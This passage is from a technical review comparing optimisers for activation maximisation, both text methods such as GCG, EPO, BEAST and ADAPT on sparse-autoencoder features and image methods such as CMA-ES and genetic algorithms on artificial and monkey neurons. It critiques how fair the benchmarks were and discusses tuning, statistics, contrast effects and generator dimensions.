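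GCG may have done better in the second experiment because it had more attempts. The published totals imply that GCG contributed three texts per feature in the first experiment and about 23 in the second, while plain EPO contributed about eight and then about 12. If results vary as much as they did for Thompson and colleagues, the best of 23 attempts could be much better than the best of three. Graham and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and the change of target may also have helped GCG.

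The permitted range of cross-entropy is also less strict than it sounds, because a value of 9 means that the language model assigns each token a probability of about 1 in 8,000 on average. Human ratings in another of the benchmark's tasks followed cross-entropy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but this supports the measure more than the upper limit of 9. The lower limit of 3, which Graham and colleagues set to exclude repetitive text, probably removed many of GPT-4o's texts for being too predictable.

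### Raw activation in ADAPT

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, ranked text optimisers by activation alone, on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They tested GCG, EPO, their own method (ADAPT) and BEAST, a gradient-free search that builds a prompt one token at a time. Their version of BEAST keeps 128 partial prompts and samples 32 possible next tokens for each from the language model's predictions. It then keeps the 128 highest-scoring extended prompts, and repeats the process until the prompts are ten tokens long.

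GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63% of the features, the opposite of the highest-token result in ContextBench. It beat BEAST on 56%, mostly because of its results in the early layers; BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. BEAST and EPO did equally well. ADAPT starts with a beam search, then mixes gradient-guided replacements with tokens from the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70% of the features, EPO on 79% and BEAST on 84%.

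Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent prompts and reported the best. EPO also had six prompts, but they competed for places in one population, which soon filled up with minor variations of a single prompt. In ContextBench, both methods had three independent starts on the highest-token target, and EPO had eight prompts per start. Readability can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because EPO also had the higher mean activation in ContextBench when Graham and colleagues counted every text.

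EPO's prompts had a clear advantage over dataset text on raw activation, but it disappeared once the prompts had to resemble normal text. In the image studies, every optimiser in a comparison used the same generator, so they could be judged on activation alone. Anyone ranking text optimisers needs to state how much fluency counts and how many starts each method had.

Fluent text isn't necessarily more informative, however. Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG and found that larger penalties lowered the activations. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features revealed what each feature responds to. A moderate penalty did not significantly change the ratings. The clarity of GCG's prompts correlated with their activations at 0.65, and ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly clearer than GCG's. A string of related words that activates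 a feature strongly may therefore be more useful for interpreting it than a fluent sentence that activates it weakly.

### Searching text without gradients

BEAST came close to GCG partly because gradients are less helpful for text than for images. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing a token is a large change. Cardoso and colleagues tested replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest at each position. Improvements were spread almost evenly across those ranks, although the largest ones were more common near the top.

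This makes BEAST the strongest evidence so far that a search without gradients can compete on text. BEAST also uses the next-token probabilities of the model under study, so it isn't a pure black-box method. A separate language model could supply those probabilities, and BEAST would then need only a score from the unit or neuron. But BEAST's settings allow up to 40,960 scored prompts per run, compared with 9,600 for GCG if each of GCG's six prompts had 32 children per round. Scoring that many prompts is feasible on a computer because BEAST skips the backward pass, but it would not be feasible with a living subject.

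Language models that write whole candidate texts need far fewer trials, but the evidence for them is weaker. GPT-4o did poorly in ContextBench, where it received no feedback on its texts. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but a misleading description misdirected GPT-4o. EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o ranked examples, but gradient search does most of the optimisation between GPT-4o's suggestions.

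More recent agents test their own guesses, but usually not to maximise activation. *From Input to Output* (2026) covers agents that propose and check explanations for features of Gemma 2 2B. One of its baselines, Claude Code, has to find a hypothesis for which at least 80% of the matching texts activate the feature and at least 80% of the near misses don't. An explanation can pass this test even if every activation is weak, so the pass rate is weak evidence of how well the agent would maximise activation.

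Language models have also written stimuli for human brains. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), GPT-4 wrote stories to activate selected voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. The researchers chose 17 voxels per person and tested whether the paragraphs written for each one raised its response. They did not feed the responses back to GPT-4, so they were testing explanations of the voxels' responses rather than searching for the strongest stimulus.

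## Whether the comparisons were fair

In the text studies, the ranking of GCG and EPO reversed, probably in part because one method had more independent starts than the other. The image studies have similar imbalances. Researchers tuned some optimisers and left others at their defaults, gave the optimisers different numbers of updates, and scored them in different ways. The table lists the main choices in Xiao and Kreiman's XDream tests, in the two benchmarks and the monkey experiment of Wang and Ponce, and in the spiking-network study of Pospelov and colleagues.

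| | XDream | Twelve optimisers | CMA-ES and genetic algorithm, simulated | CMA-ES and genetic algorithm, monkeys | Portfolio and tensor trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | All three methods, separately for noiseless and noisy units | None (library defaults) | CholeskyCMA and SphereCMA; genetic algorithm kept its 2019 settings | None beyond the simulations | Several tensor-train versions tried; basic Portfolio |
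| Start | 20 random codes | Library defaults | CMA-ES at the origin; CholeskyCMA's step size 3.0 | 40 codes made from texture images | Random tensor train; Portfolio's defaults |
| Population | 20 for the genetic algorithm | Each optimiser's default | 40 | 40 in the first generation | 5, 10 or 25 for tensor trains |
| Budget | 10,000 images | 3,000 images | 3,000 images | 20 to 80 rounds | Curve shown in detail up to 12,000 |
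| Score | Best image of the last generation | Highest reading, noise included | Highest noise-free activation | Average of the final generation | Activation by the optimised image |
| Divided by | Best of 1.4 million photographs | Best reading by any optimiser | Best noise-free activation by any optimiser | CholeskyCMA's best generation | Scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Sample | 100 units in each of 5 layers | 1,500 runs per optimiser, 10 layers | 1,050 runs per optimiser, 70 units | 12 sessions, 2 monkeys | Curve for one neuron |
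| Test | Over units, corrected for 20 comparisons | Unpaired t-test over runs | Unpaired t-test and analysis of variance over runs | Paired t-test over sessions | None given |

### Uneven tuning

Settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the first benchmark, CMA scored 4.4 times as much as RescaledCMA, which differs from it only in scale. In the second benchmark, CholeskyCMA scored only 1.67 times as much as the genetic algorithm. That comparison probably favoured CholeskyCMA, because Wang and Ponce had tuned its initial step size and how often it updates its matrix, but ran the genetic algorithm with the settings Ponce and colleagues used in 2019.

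Two findings suggest that the advantage was small. The original CMA and DiagonalCMA did about as well as CholeskyCMA, even though Wang and Ponce report no tuning for either. Xiao and Kreiman also found that their genetic algorithm's performance changed little over wide ranges of each setting.

Neither reason is conclusive. The user has to choose an initial step size for CMA-ES, and Wang and Ponce give their value, 3.0, only for CholeskyCMA. If they used the same value for the other two versions, all three benefited from the tuning. Xiao and Kreiman varied one setting at a time around their own defaults, with 10,000 images per run. The 2019 settings differ from those defaults in population size, selectivity, inheritance, mutation rate and mutation size all at once, and the second benchmark allowed only 3,000 images. A run took 16.6 seconds, so tuning the genetic algorithm for that benchmark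 by trying 100 combinations of settings on 20 units would have taken only about nine hours.

The units used for tuning should also be different from those used for testing, because a setting chosen on the test units will partly fit their peculiarities and score a little too high. Wang and Ponce don't say which units they used. The risk is small for CholeskyCMA, since they tuned only two settings and the gap between it and the genetic algorithm is wide. It is more serious for SphereCMA, because its overall lead over CholeskyCMA was only 7%.

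SphereCMA's schedule also fits the benchmark's budget. The example in *Activation Maximization Optimizer Development*, the code repository, sets it for 75 generations, with the angle falling from 50 to 7.33 (presumably degrees). If a session ended early, the angle would still be wide. With standard CMA-ES, the experimenter doesn't need to know the number of generations in advance. The same example starts CholeskyCMA with a step size of 2.0, so a laboratory that copies it won't be running the tuned version.

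The XDream tests were fairer, and their tuning and test units can have overlapped very little. In the preprint, Xiao and Kreiman tuned on only three units from each output layer. An output layer has 1,000 units, so a random sample of 100 would include 0.3 of the tuning units on average. The separate tuning for noisy units is a strength, because it means unsuitable settings weren't the only reason the gradient estimators lost under noise.

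Leaving every optimiser at its defaults, as in the first benchmark, can favour some over others, because developers choose defaults with certain dimensions and budgets in mind. TBPSA's default population, for example, was larger than the whole budget. A high score at default settings shows that an algorithm can handle the task, but a low score may only mean that the defaults don't suit it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for CMA and DiagonalCMA than against the ten optimisers below them.

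Pospelov and colleagues tried several tensor-train methods, found PROTES the most effective, and then ran three versions of it against the Portfolio. Taking the best result from several versions makes a method look better than it is. Suppose the three were equally good, and their results on a neuron varied independently with a standard deviation of 10%. The highest result would then be about 8% above their true average by luck. If the reported advantage of 10 to 20% refers to whichever version did best on each neuron, luck could account for much of it.

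### Population size and the number of updates

At a fixed budget, an optimiser with a smaller population can update more often. Wang and Ponce note in a caption that CMA and DiagonalCMA, the two best optimisers in the first benchmark, also went through the most generations. The usual default population for CMA-ES is

$$\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3 \ln d \rfloor ,$$

or 28 in 4,096 dimensions. This gives 107 generations in 3,000 images.

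Frequent updates alone don't produce a good result. OnePlusOne can replace its parent after every image, so it had up to 3,000 chances to improve, but it scored only 0.181. (The generation count in the caption must work differently for this algorithm.) RescaledCMA presumably had the same population as CMA and scored even lower than OnePlusOne. Frequent updates probably helped CMA against algorithms that need larger populations, but we can't tell from the benchmark how much.

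The second benchmark removes this difference, since the genetic algorithm and every version of CMA-ES had 75 generations of 40 images. But a population of 40 may not suit every method equally well. Xiao and Kreiman's tuning led to a population of 20 for their genetic algorithm, which would allow 150 generations in 3,000 images. Any imbalance would therefore disadvantage the genetic algorithm, though their tests suggest that population size matters little within a broad range.

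Changing the population size of CMA-ES also changes how long its codes become. At a constant step size, random movement takes the centre about $\sigma\sqrt{dT/\mu_{\text{eff}}}$ from the origin after $T$ generations. A population of 40 gives $T = 75$ and $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 11.3$, while a population of 28 gives $T = 107$ and $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 8.1$. The smaller population therefore ends with codes about 40% longer, which alone gives its images more contrast.

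### How much of the lead is contrast?

Nearly all codes drawn from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions have a length between 62 and 66. If random search used this distribution, its images had low contrast throughout. CholeskyCMA's first samples are three times as long, about 192. By the end of a run, its centre is 395 from the origin and the samples around it have a length of about 422. By the formula above, the CMA in the first benchmark, which also included random search, would have reached about 230 from a starting spread of 1.

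The codes grow nearly as long when the scores are random, so the unit's responses explain almost none of the extra length. Part of CholeskyCMA's lead over other methods may therefore come from a gain in contrast that would have occurred whatever images the unit responded to.

The effect could be large. AlexNet's layers compute weighted sums and set negative results to zero, so if we ignore the constant offsets in those sums, doubling an image's contrast would double a unit's activation until the pixels reached black or white. In the noise-free runs of the first benchmark, CMA scored 5.8 times as high as random search, with codes perhaps 3.6 times as long. Contrast might explain more than half of that ratio on a logarithmic scale.

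The genetic algorithm's codes were probably shorter than CholeskyCMA's too. Each mutation moves a child by about 24. If all 75 generations in a line of descent added such a move at right angles to the code, its length would reach $24\sqrt{75}$, or 208. The real length may be lower, because the ten best codes pass on without mutating, or higher, because the search may favour mutations that increase contrast. At 208, the codes would be about half as long as CholeskyCMA's. If the network responds in proportion to contrast, that difference would be more than enough to produce the 67% lead.

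The scores at different noise levels suggest that contrast isn't the whole explanation. CholeskyCMA's codes grow by about the same amount whether the scores are useful or random, so the gain from contrast should be about the same at every noise level. Yet its average score was 0.726 without noise and 0.424 at the highest noise level. A run with random scores would presumably have done no better than 0.424. If so, at least 0.30 of the noise-free score came from using the unit's responses.

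Noise also lowered CholeskyCMA's score by a larger percentage than the genetic algorithm's. Contrast can't explain this difference if it multiplies all of an optimiser's scores by the same factor. CholeskyCMA probably makes better use of accurate scores, although the genetic algorithm's repeated tests of its best codes may also explain part of the difference.

A direct control for random search would be to run CMA-ES with random scores and still record the unit's response to each image. The codes would lengthen as usual, but the search would have no information about which images activate the unit. The difference between random search and this control would measure the effect of contrast, and the difference between the control and an ordinary run would measure the effect of selection. Wang and Ponce already have about 100 runs with random scores, judging by the degrees of freedom in their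 test of code length, but they report only the paths. They would only need to pass the images from those runs through the units.

The simplest control for the genetic algorithm is to rescale every code to the same length, say 300, just before the generator turns it into an image. The comparison would then depend only on the codes' patterns. The mutation size would need retuning, because a mutation of length 24 changes the direction of a long code less than that of a short one.

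In the monkey experiment, both optimisers started from the same 40 texture codes, so their images had equal contrast at first, but contrast may have diverged as the search went on. A check at the end of a session could test whether this affected the comparison. Showing twenty final images from each optimiser ten times each, adjusted to equal contrast, would take 100 seconds at four images per second.

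Whether contrast should count towards CMA-ES's lead depends on the purpose. A physiologist who wants the strongest possible response can fairly count it, but could perhaps get the same benefit by raising the contrast of the genetic algorithm's images. For someone who wants to know which pattern a cell prefers, the part of the lead that comes from contrast is irrelevant.

### Repeated runs on the same unit

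The second benchmark has 1,050 runs per optimiser but only 70 units, each tested 15 times. Wang and Ponce's t-tests treat all the runs as independent. If two runs on the same unit have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ runs in groups of $m$ carry as much information about the average as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,050 runs are worth about 131.

This makes the published p-values too small, but the use of unpaired tests makes them too large. Every optimiser ran on the same units, and a unit that is hard for one optimiser is probably hard for the others. A paired test would remove that shared variation by subtracting the optimisers' scores unit by unit.

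The published averages allow a rough correction. The table below shows the results of testing whether the difference is consistent across layers, using one pair of scores per layer, averaged over noise levels.

| Difference | Published test over runs | Paired test over layers |
|---|---|---|
| CMA above DiagonalCMA, first benchmark | $t = 3.80$, $p = 0.00014$ | $t = 3.7$, $p = 0.005$ |
| SphereCMA (exponential) above CholeskyCMA | $t = 4.03$, $p = 0.00006$ | $t = 5.9$, $p = 0.001$ |
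| SphereCMA (exponential) above DiagonalCMA | $t = 3.30$, $p = 0.001$ | $t = 2.2$, $p = 0.07$ |

SphereCMA's overall advantage over DiagonalCMA is no longer significant. SphereCMA was behind in the two earliest layers and well ahead in the output layer, so the average depends on which layers the benchmark includes. CMA's small lead over DiagonalCMA is more robust, but it is still based on noisy scores. The genetic algorithm would remain last under any reasonable correction.

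With only seven or ten layers, this test has little statistical power, and the layers of one network aren't a random sample. Pairing the scores by unit would be better, and anyone can do this because *Activation Maximization Optimizer Development* includes the raw benchmark results.

The other tests have fewer problems of this kind. Xiao and Kreiman compared the methods across units and controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The monkey experiment used a paired test with one pair per session.

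### Which score, and divided by what

Every score in the first table except the monkey experiment's depends on a single best image. This favours an optimiser that tests many different images over one that produces consistently good ones. When the score is that of the best image in the last generation, a larger generation also tends to score higher. On average, the best of 20 normally distributed values is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 is 2.16.

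A better way to score optimisers on noisy units would be to choose a final image using only the noisy readings, as an experimenter in a laboratory would, and then measure the unit's response to that image without noise. For CMA-ES, the chosen image could simply be the one made from the final mean. An optimiser would get no credit for finding an excellent image that could not be identified from the noisy readings.

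The divisor can also affect a ranking. Wang and Ponce divided by the highest activation that any optimiser in the comparison reached, so each average depends on which other optimisers were included.

Suppose optimiser X reaches 60 on one unit and 100 on another, while Y reaches 100 and 70. Dividing by the best result on each unit gives X an average of 0.80 and Y an average of 0.85. Now suppose a third optimiser does poorly on the second unit but reaches 200 on the first, so that the first unit counts for half as much in the averages of X and Y. X falls to 0.65 and Y to 0.60, and their ranking reverses although neither has produced a different image.

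This couldn't plausibly put the genetic algorithm ahead, since it lost every comparison, but it could change the ranking of the CMA-ES versions, whose averages are close. Xiao and Kreiman's divisor, the highest activation from any ImageNet photograph, doesn't depend on which optimisers are compared.

### A reference from gradient ascent

For artificial units, researchers could also set the divisor by gradient ascent through the generator, but neither of Wang and Ponce's benchmarks includes such a reference. CholeskyCMA averaged 73% of the best result that any optimiser found without noise, but we don't know how that best result compares with the highest activation the generator's images could produce. If it is close to that limit, further work on optimisers has little to offer, but if it is only a third of the limit, the ranking among black-box methods might matter less than how far they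 all fall short.

Gradient ascent wouldn't give a true maximum either. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, show that it can fail on very simple functions. One of their examples has a single pixel $x$ between −1 (black) and 1 (white):

$$f(x) = L(x) + L(-0.2x), \qquad L(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > 0 \\ 0.1u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

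A white pixel scores 0.98 and a black one 0.10. But for any negative $x$ the slope is $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, so an ascent that starts from dark grey moves to black and stays there.

Real networks have similar problems. Linse and colleagues optimised images for the output units of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. After 500 steps, ordinary gradient ascent reached a mean activation of about 300. Calculating the gradient as if the network passed on some of its negative signals raised this to about 330. When they also blurred and rotated the image slightly after each step, the two methods reached about 100 and 130 respectively in the same number of steps. Ordinary gradient ascent was therefore about 9% below the other method without the blurring and rotation, and about 23% below with them.

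Those searches ran on pixels, so their activations can't be used to normalise those from a search over codes. A usable reference would be the highest activation that gradient ascent reaches through the same generator from many starting codes. The norm of the codes would also need a limit. Otherwise gradient ascent could raise the activation by increasing the norm, and the black-box methods would be measured against a level of contrast that wasn't available to them.

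### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Researchers who benchmark optimisers distinguish fixed-budget results from fixed-target results. A fixed-budget result compares the scores that methods reach with the same number of evaluations. A fixed-target result compares how many evaluations they need to reach a score set in advance. All the main image comparisons give fixed-budget results, which suit a laboratory whose sessions have a set length. But an experimenter can't work out from a 67% higher activation how many fewer images CholeskyCMA would need to reach the same score.

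COCO, the software that runs the BBOB tests, uses fixed targets for this reason. Some runs never reach the target, and leaving them out would flatter an unreliable method. The usual measure therefore charges the failures to the successes:

$$\text{expected images per success} = \frac{\text{images used in all runs, up to success or the end}}{\text{number of runs that reached the target}} .$$

If six of ten runs reach the target after 1,500 images each, and the other four use all 3,000 without reaching it, the total is 21,000 images, or 3,500 per success. A slower method that always succeeds after 2,400 images would be the better choice.

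*Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, the project page, suggests a different measure of speed, the area under the curve of activation against images shown. It counts a larger area as better if two optimisers reach the same final activation. They rarely do here, so the area usually mixes speed with final activation. Publishing the curves for all units would let readers work out results for any budget and target.

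The most useful addition to the monkey experiment would be a fixed-target result, such as the number of images CholeskyCMA needed to match the genetic algorithm's final response. The experiment would also need a stopping rule set in advance. Wang and Ponce don't say which optimiser's response decided when a session ended. If it was CholeskyCMA's, the genetic algorithm may sometimes have been stopped too early. Their plot of average progress also extends the shorter sessions as flat lines, so it can't show any improvement that might have followed. The paired test doesn't depend on those lines, but it still depends on when each session ended.

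Giving each optimiser the same number of images is fair for experiments on animals, where time is scarce, but someone studying thousands of artificial units may care more about running time. In the second benchmark, the original CMA took 97 seconds to test 3,000 images. The genetic algorithm could have tested about 17,500 in that time, and nobody has reported which would then do better. DiagonalCMA took only 6.6 seconds to test 3,000 images, while the genetic algorithm could have tested only about 1,200 in that time, so limiting time instead of the number of images would increase DiagonalCMA's advantage.

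## How far the rankings hold at other budgets, dimensions and generators

CMA-ES has beaten the genetic algorithm only in searches that used up to about 3,000 images and the 4,096-dimensional codes of the fc6 generator. A laboratory with more recording time or a newer generator has to extrapolate from that result. Extrapolating seems reasonable for longer sessions with the same generator, but less so for very short ones. For generators such as BigGAN, there is hardly any evidence to extrapolate from.

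### Where the tests lie

The table gives the number of images per dimension for the main image comparisons. An optimiser with less than one image per dimension could not have tried every direction even once. The figures for the monkey experiments assume 40 images per round for each optimiser.

| Comparison | Dimensions | Images per run | Images per dimension | Optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XDream tests | 4,096 | 10,000 | 2.4 | Genetic algorithm, finite differences, natural evolution strategies |
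| Two simulated benchmarks | 4,096 | 3,000 | 0.7 | Twelve from Nevergrad, then the genetic algorithm, CMA-ES and SphereCMA |
| Monkey experiment | 4,096 | 800 to 3,200 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Genetic algorithm, CholeskyCMA |
| Spiking network | 128 | 1,000 to 12,000 (range plotted in detail) | 8 to 94 | Portfolio, tensor trains |

These comparisons cover only two dimensionalities, and the spiking study also used a different generator and a different kind of network. If its ranking differs from the others, we can't tell whether the dimensionality, the generator or the network is responsible. The genetic algorithm was tested at both 3,000 and 10,000 images, but against different competitors, so no two optimisers have a published comparison at both budgets.

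Part of this gap would be easy to fill, because one long run also gives the result for every shorter budget if the algorithm doesn't need to know the budget in advance. This works for the genetic algorithm and standard CMA-ES, but not for SphereCMA or NGOpt. At the speeds Wang and Ponce measured, running DiagonalCMA for 30,000 images on each of their 70 AlexNet units would take about 77 minutes, and the genetic algorithm would take a little over three hours.

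### Shorter and longer sessions

Most of the published curves of activation against images shown are for single units, so they can't show whether the leading optimiser usually changes as the budget grows. Wang and Ponce plot the twelve Nevergrad optimisers on one output unit of ResNet50 and the later contenders on one output unit of AlexNet, both without noise. The curve from Pospelov and colleagues is for one neuron in the first spiking layer.

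CMA-ES is likely to be weakest at small budgets, because its early samples are mostly random displacement. The centre's share of a sample's squared length is about $t/(t + \mu_{\text{eff}})$ after $t$ generations, by the same approximation as for the angle between samples. With 40 codes per generation, this share reaches a half only after about 450 images, then rises to 69% after 1,000, 87% after 3,000 and 96% after 10,000.

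The 2019 genetic algorithm can exploit a good early image sooner, because each child inherits most of its components from one parent. It may therefore lead for the first few hundred images. An experimenter with time for only 1,000 images could make CMA-ES narrow its search earlier by using the default population of 28 instead of 40, which would raise the centre's share from 69% to 82%. But each update would then average fewer codes, which gives less protection against noise.

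CMA-ES should lose some of its contrast advantage in longer sessions. If the step size stayed at 2.31, random movement alone would carry the centre about 700 from the origin after 250 generations, compared with 381 after 75. By a similar estimate, the genetic algorithm's codes would reach a length of about 380 after 250 generations, nearly the length at which CholeskyCMA finished its 3,000-image runs. Lengthening a code adds little contrast once pixels reach black or white, so the genetic algorithm could catch up.

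But a longer run should also make CMA-ES search more effectively, because guided movement grows in proportion to the number of generations and random movement only with its square root. In the simulated searches, the guided movement was roughly 55 after 75 generations, or 14% of the random movement. If guided movement continued at the same rate, it would reach 26% of the random movement after 250 generations. It must slow down near a peak, so 26% is optimistic. Still, there is no reason here to expect the genetic algorithm to overtake CMA-ES at 10,000 images.

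A larger budget would not adapt the covariance matrix much further. After 3,000 images, the widest spread of DiagonalCMA's sampling distribution is 6% wider than its narrowest. If the distribution kept stretching at the same rate, the difference would be only about 22% after 10,000 images.

### What general benchmarks can add

Standard test suites cover many more problems, but with few variables and very large budgets. Schaul (2012), in *Comparing Natural Evolution Strategies to BIPOP-CMA-ES*, tested BIPOP-CMA-ES and xNES on 54 functions from the BBOB suite, 30 of them noisy, in 2 to 40 dimensions. BIPOP-CMA-ES, which won the 2009 BBOB competition, is a version of CMA-ES that restarts with different population sizes. xNES is a natural evolution strategy that follows the natural gradient and learns a full covariance matrix, unlike the simple version in the XDream tests. Schaul added a rule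 to xNES that adjusts the learning rate of the step size during the run.

BIPOP-CMA-ES was consistently better on 18 functions in both 5 and 20 dimensions, and xNES on six. On the noisy functions alone, the count was 12 to two. xNES also had some help, because its restart rule used the known value of the optimum. Schaul acknowledges that BBOB's guidelines don't allow this, and such a rule couldn't be used on a neuron.

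These tests generally support CMA-ES, but they show that a ranking can change with the budget. The table gives the expected number of evaluations needed to come within a given distance of the optimum in 20 dimensions, calculated from Schaul's published ratios.

| Function | Distance from optimum | BIPOP-CMA-ES | xNES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-ellipsoid | 10 | 1,350 | 2,570 |
| Step-ellipsoid | 0.1 | 33,000 | 9,500 |
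| Sum of different powers | 10 | 290 | 200 |
| Sum of different powers | 0.1 | 1,100 | 4,300 |

On the step-ellipsoid, a landscape of flat steps, BIPOP-CMA-ES starts faster, but xNES is first to reach the target closer to the optimum. On the sum of different powers, xNES starts faster and BIPOP-CMA-ES reaches the closer target first. All four differences are significant. Someone who compared the two optimisers only on short runs would therefore pick the wrong one for a long run on either function.

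Changing the number of dimensions can also reverse a ranking. On both the sum of different powers and the sharp ridge functions, xNES reached the finest target significantly faster than BIPOP-CMA-ES in 5 dimensions but significantly slower in 20.

These results don't show where the curves would cross for a neuron. Schaul's tests allowed a total of $10^5 d^{1.5}$ evaluations, which is 141,000 per dimension for the smallest problems and 632,000 for the largest. Wang and Ponce allowed 0.7 per dimension. Even on the sphere, the simplest function in the suite, both optimisers needed more than 300 evaluations in 20 dimensions, or about 16 per dimension, to reach the coarsest target.

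The two optimisers would also lose much of what distinguishes them in 4,096 dimensions. The default learning rate for the covariance matrix in xNES is

$$\eta = \frac{3\,(3 + \ln d)}{5\,d^{1.5}},$$

or 0.04 in 20 dimensions and 0.000026 in 4,096. With so low a rate, xNES would search with an almost round cloud, as CMA-ES does. Its advantages on functions where it learns the landscape's shape better would therefore be unlikely to carry over.

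Much of the gain from large-scale versions of CMA-ES is in computing time, which doesn't reduce the number of images that a monkey has to see. They may therefore be less suited to these experiments than their design for problems with thousands of variables suggests. Wang and Ponce took CholeskyCMA from Ilya Loshchilov's 2015 work on large-scale black-box optimisation, and DiagonalCMA from Akimoto and Hansen.

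The LSGO problems also have enough variables, but they mainly test whether an optimiser can split a problem into independent parts. NGOpt has a separate rule for short searches with budgets below 30 times the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, that rule applies equally to budgets of 3,000 and 100,000 images, although only the larger budget lets an optimiser test every axis. Wang and Ponce's benchmarks are the most relevant evidence for budgets smaller than the number of dimensions.

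### Searching 500 directions instead of 4,096

A search doesn't have to use all 4,096 dimensions, because most directions barely change the image. In the generators that Wang and Ponce studied in 2021, the image changed 5 to 10 orders of magnitude faster along some directions than along others.

Some directions barely affect the image and others transform it, but a search with a round cloud would hardly reveal this. A random direction is a mixture of all the underlying directions, so its rate of change is a weighted average of theirs. Wang and Ponce show that, in $d$ dimensions, the variance of the rate between random directions is only $2/(d+2)$ times the variance between the underlying directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 2.2% as large, so almost every random mutation changes the image at about the same rate.

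For a search to rely on a fixed set of directions, they also have to be similar throughout the code space. Wang and Ponce took the main directions at one code, measured their effects at another, and correlated these with the effects of the second code's own main directions, on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was between 0.92 and 0.99 for generators with an architecture like fc6's, and 0.93 for BigGAN. For two versions of StyleGAN, it was only 0.64 to 0.73 for the input codes, but 0.87 to 0.89 for the second code that StyleGAN converts its input into. A fixed set of directions should therefore work well for fc6 and BigGAN, but less well for StyleGAN's input codes.

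Wang and Ponce's CMAES-Hessian, like the HessianCMA in their 2026 experiments, searches only the directions that change the image most. It also takes smaller steps along directions that change the image faster. For example, if one unit along direction A changes the image ten times as much as one unit along B, a step along A can be a tenth as long as a step along B and change the image by the same amount.

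Wang and Ponce cut the search from 4,096 dimensions to 500 on AlexNet units with the fc6 generator. This didn't lower the maximum activation, and the search used images more efficiently. The maximum didn't rise either, probably because the full search already made its progress along the useful directions.

The smaller space might considerably change the ranking of the other optimisers. With 500 dimensions, a session of 3,000 images provides six images per dimension. The default first population for TBPSA would shrink from 16,384 to 2,000, so TBPSA could make at least one update. Finite differences could measure the slope along all 500 axes with 1,000 images, so a session would allow three complete steps if the readings weren't too noisy. The genetic algorithm could also confine its mutations to the 500 directions. These optimisers might still not beat CMA-ES, but several of the poor results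 in the first benchmark came from having more dimensions than images.

CMA-ES would still sample from a nearly spherical distribution unless the experimenter supplied a better-shaped one, because the default learning rates would replace only 0.6% of the covariance matrix in 75 generations. The tensor-train methods would gain less than one might hope, because writing 500 numbers as six binary digits each gives 3,000 components, and Batsheva and colleagues reported technical difficulties at 1,000.

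Wang and Ponce also found evidence that rotating the code space can help. ADAM, a common gradient method, scales the step for each component separately, so it works best when the landscape's main directions line up with the components. In searches for codes that reproduce a given picture, ADAM got closer to the target when they used the eigenvectors of the image-change matrix as the axes. DiagonalCMA also scales each component separately, so the same rotation might help it in late layers.

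### BigGAN and StyleGAN

In BigGAN's 256-dimensional space, CMAES-Hessian reached higher activations than ordinary CMA-ES, with $p < 10^{-6}$ in paired tests. This qualifies the later finding that covariance adaptation doesn't explain CMA-ES's success. The search may have too few images to learn a useful shape for its sampling distribution, but a good shape supplied in advance can help. The gain could have come from the scaled steps, the smaller number of directions or both.

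Wang and Ponce didn't include a genetic algorithm in this test, so it can't show whether CMA-ES still outperforms genetic algorithms in BigGAN. Their later monkey experiments, which used two generators, don't show this either, because both searches in each session used CMA-ES.

SphereCMA's fixed code norm of 300 also doesn't transfer to BigGAN or StyleGAN. Increasing the norm of an fc6 code mainly raises contrast, but in those two generators it also changes the content of the image, so Wang and Ponce recommend exploring different norms during the search.

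Ordinary CMA-ES has a related problem, because its codes lengthen even when the scores are random. Suppose a generator learned from codes drawn from a standard Gaussian, and CMA-ES starts at the origin with a step size of 1. If the step size stays constant, the centre's distance from the origin after 75 generations, divided by the length of a typical training code, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{75}{11.3}} = 2.6 .$$

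The number of dimensions cancels out. In BigGAN, the search would drift towards images generated from long codes, whether or not the neuron prefers them. An optimiser that kept its codes within the usual range of lengths might do better than CMA-ES there, even if it did worse with fc6.

Discarding directions may also be riskier with these generators. Wang and Ponce showed 185 people the effect of moving codes along different directions in four generators, including BigGAN and two versions of StyleGAN2. In the directions that change the image least, 48.5% still reported seeing a change, compared with 93.5% in the directions that change it most. The steps were 5 to 10 times larger in the weak directions, which may partly explain the 48.5%. A search confined to the strong directions would lose some visible detail that a selective neuron might respond to.

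### The same optimiser with a different objective

Later researchers have relied on the 2022 benchmark for searches quite unlike those it tested. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that look very different from a reference image but activate the same unit about as strongly. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, uses CMA-ES, and they justify the computation it requires by citing Wang and Ponce's result on living neurons. They didn't compare CMA-ES with another optimiser.

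A typical search begins with an image that XDream has evolved for the unit, which serves as the reference. The method then does the following:

1. Generate 50 images from random codes.
2. Measure how strongly each image activates the unit, and how far the image is from the reference, either in its pixels or in the activity of an earlier layer.
3. Sort the images into Pareto fronts. No image in a front beats another in the same front on both measures, and images whose activation is closest to the reference's rank first within each front.
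4. Let CMA-ES update its distribution from the best 30% of this ranking, draw 50 new codes, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

CMA-ES suits this procedure because it needs only a ranking of the candidates. The 2019 genetic algorithm chooses parents by the size of their scores, so an experimenter would first have to combine the two measures into one number. This reason for choosing CMA-ES doesn't depend on the benchmark.

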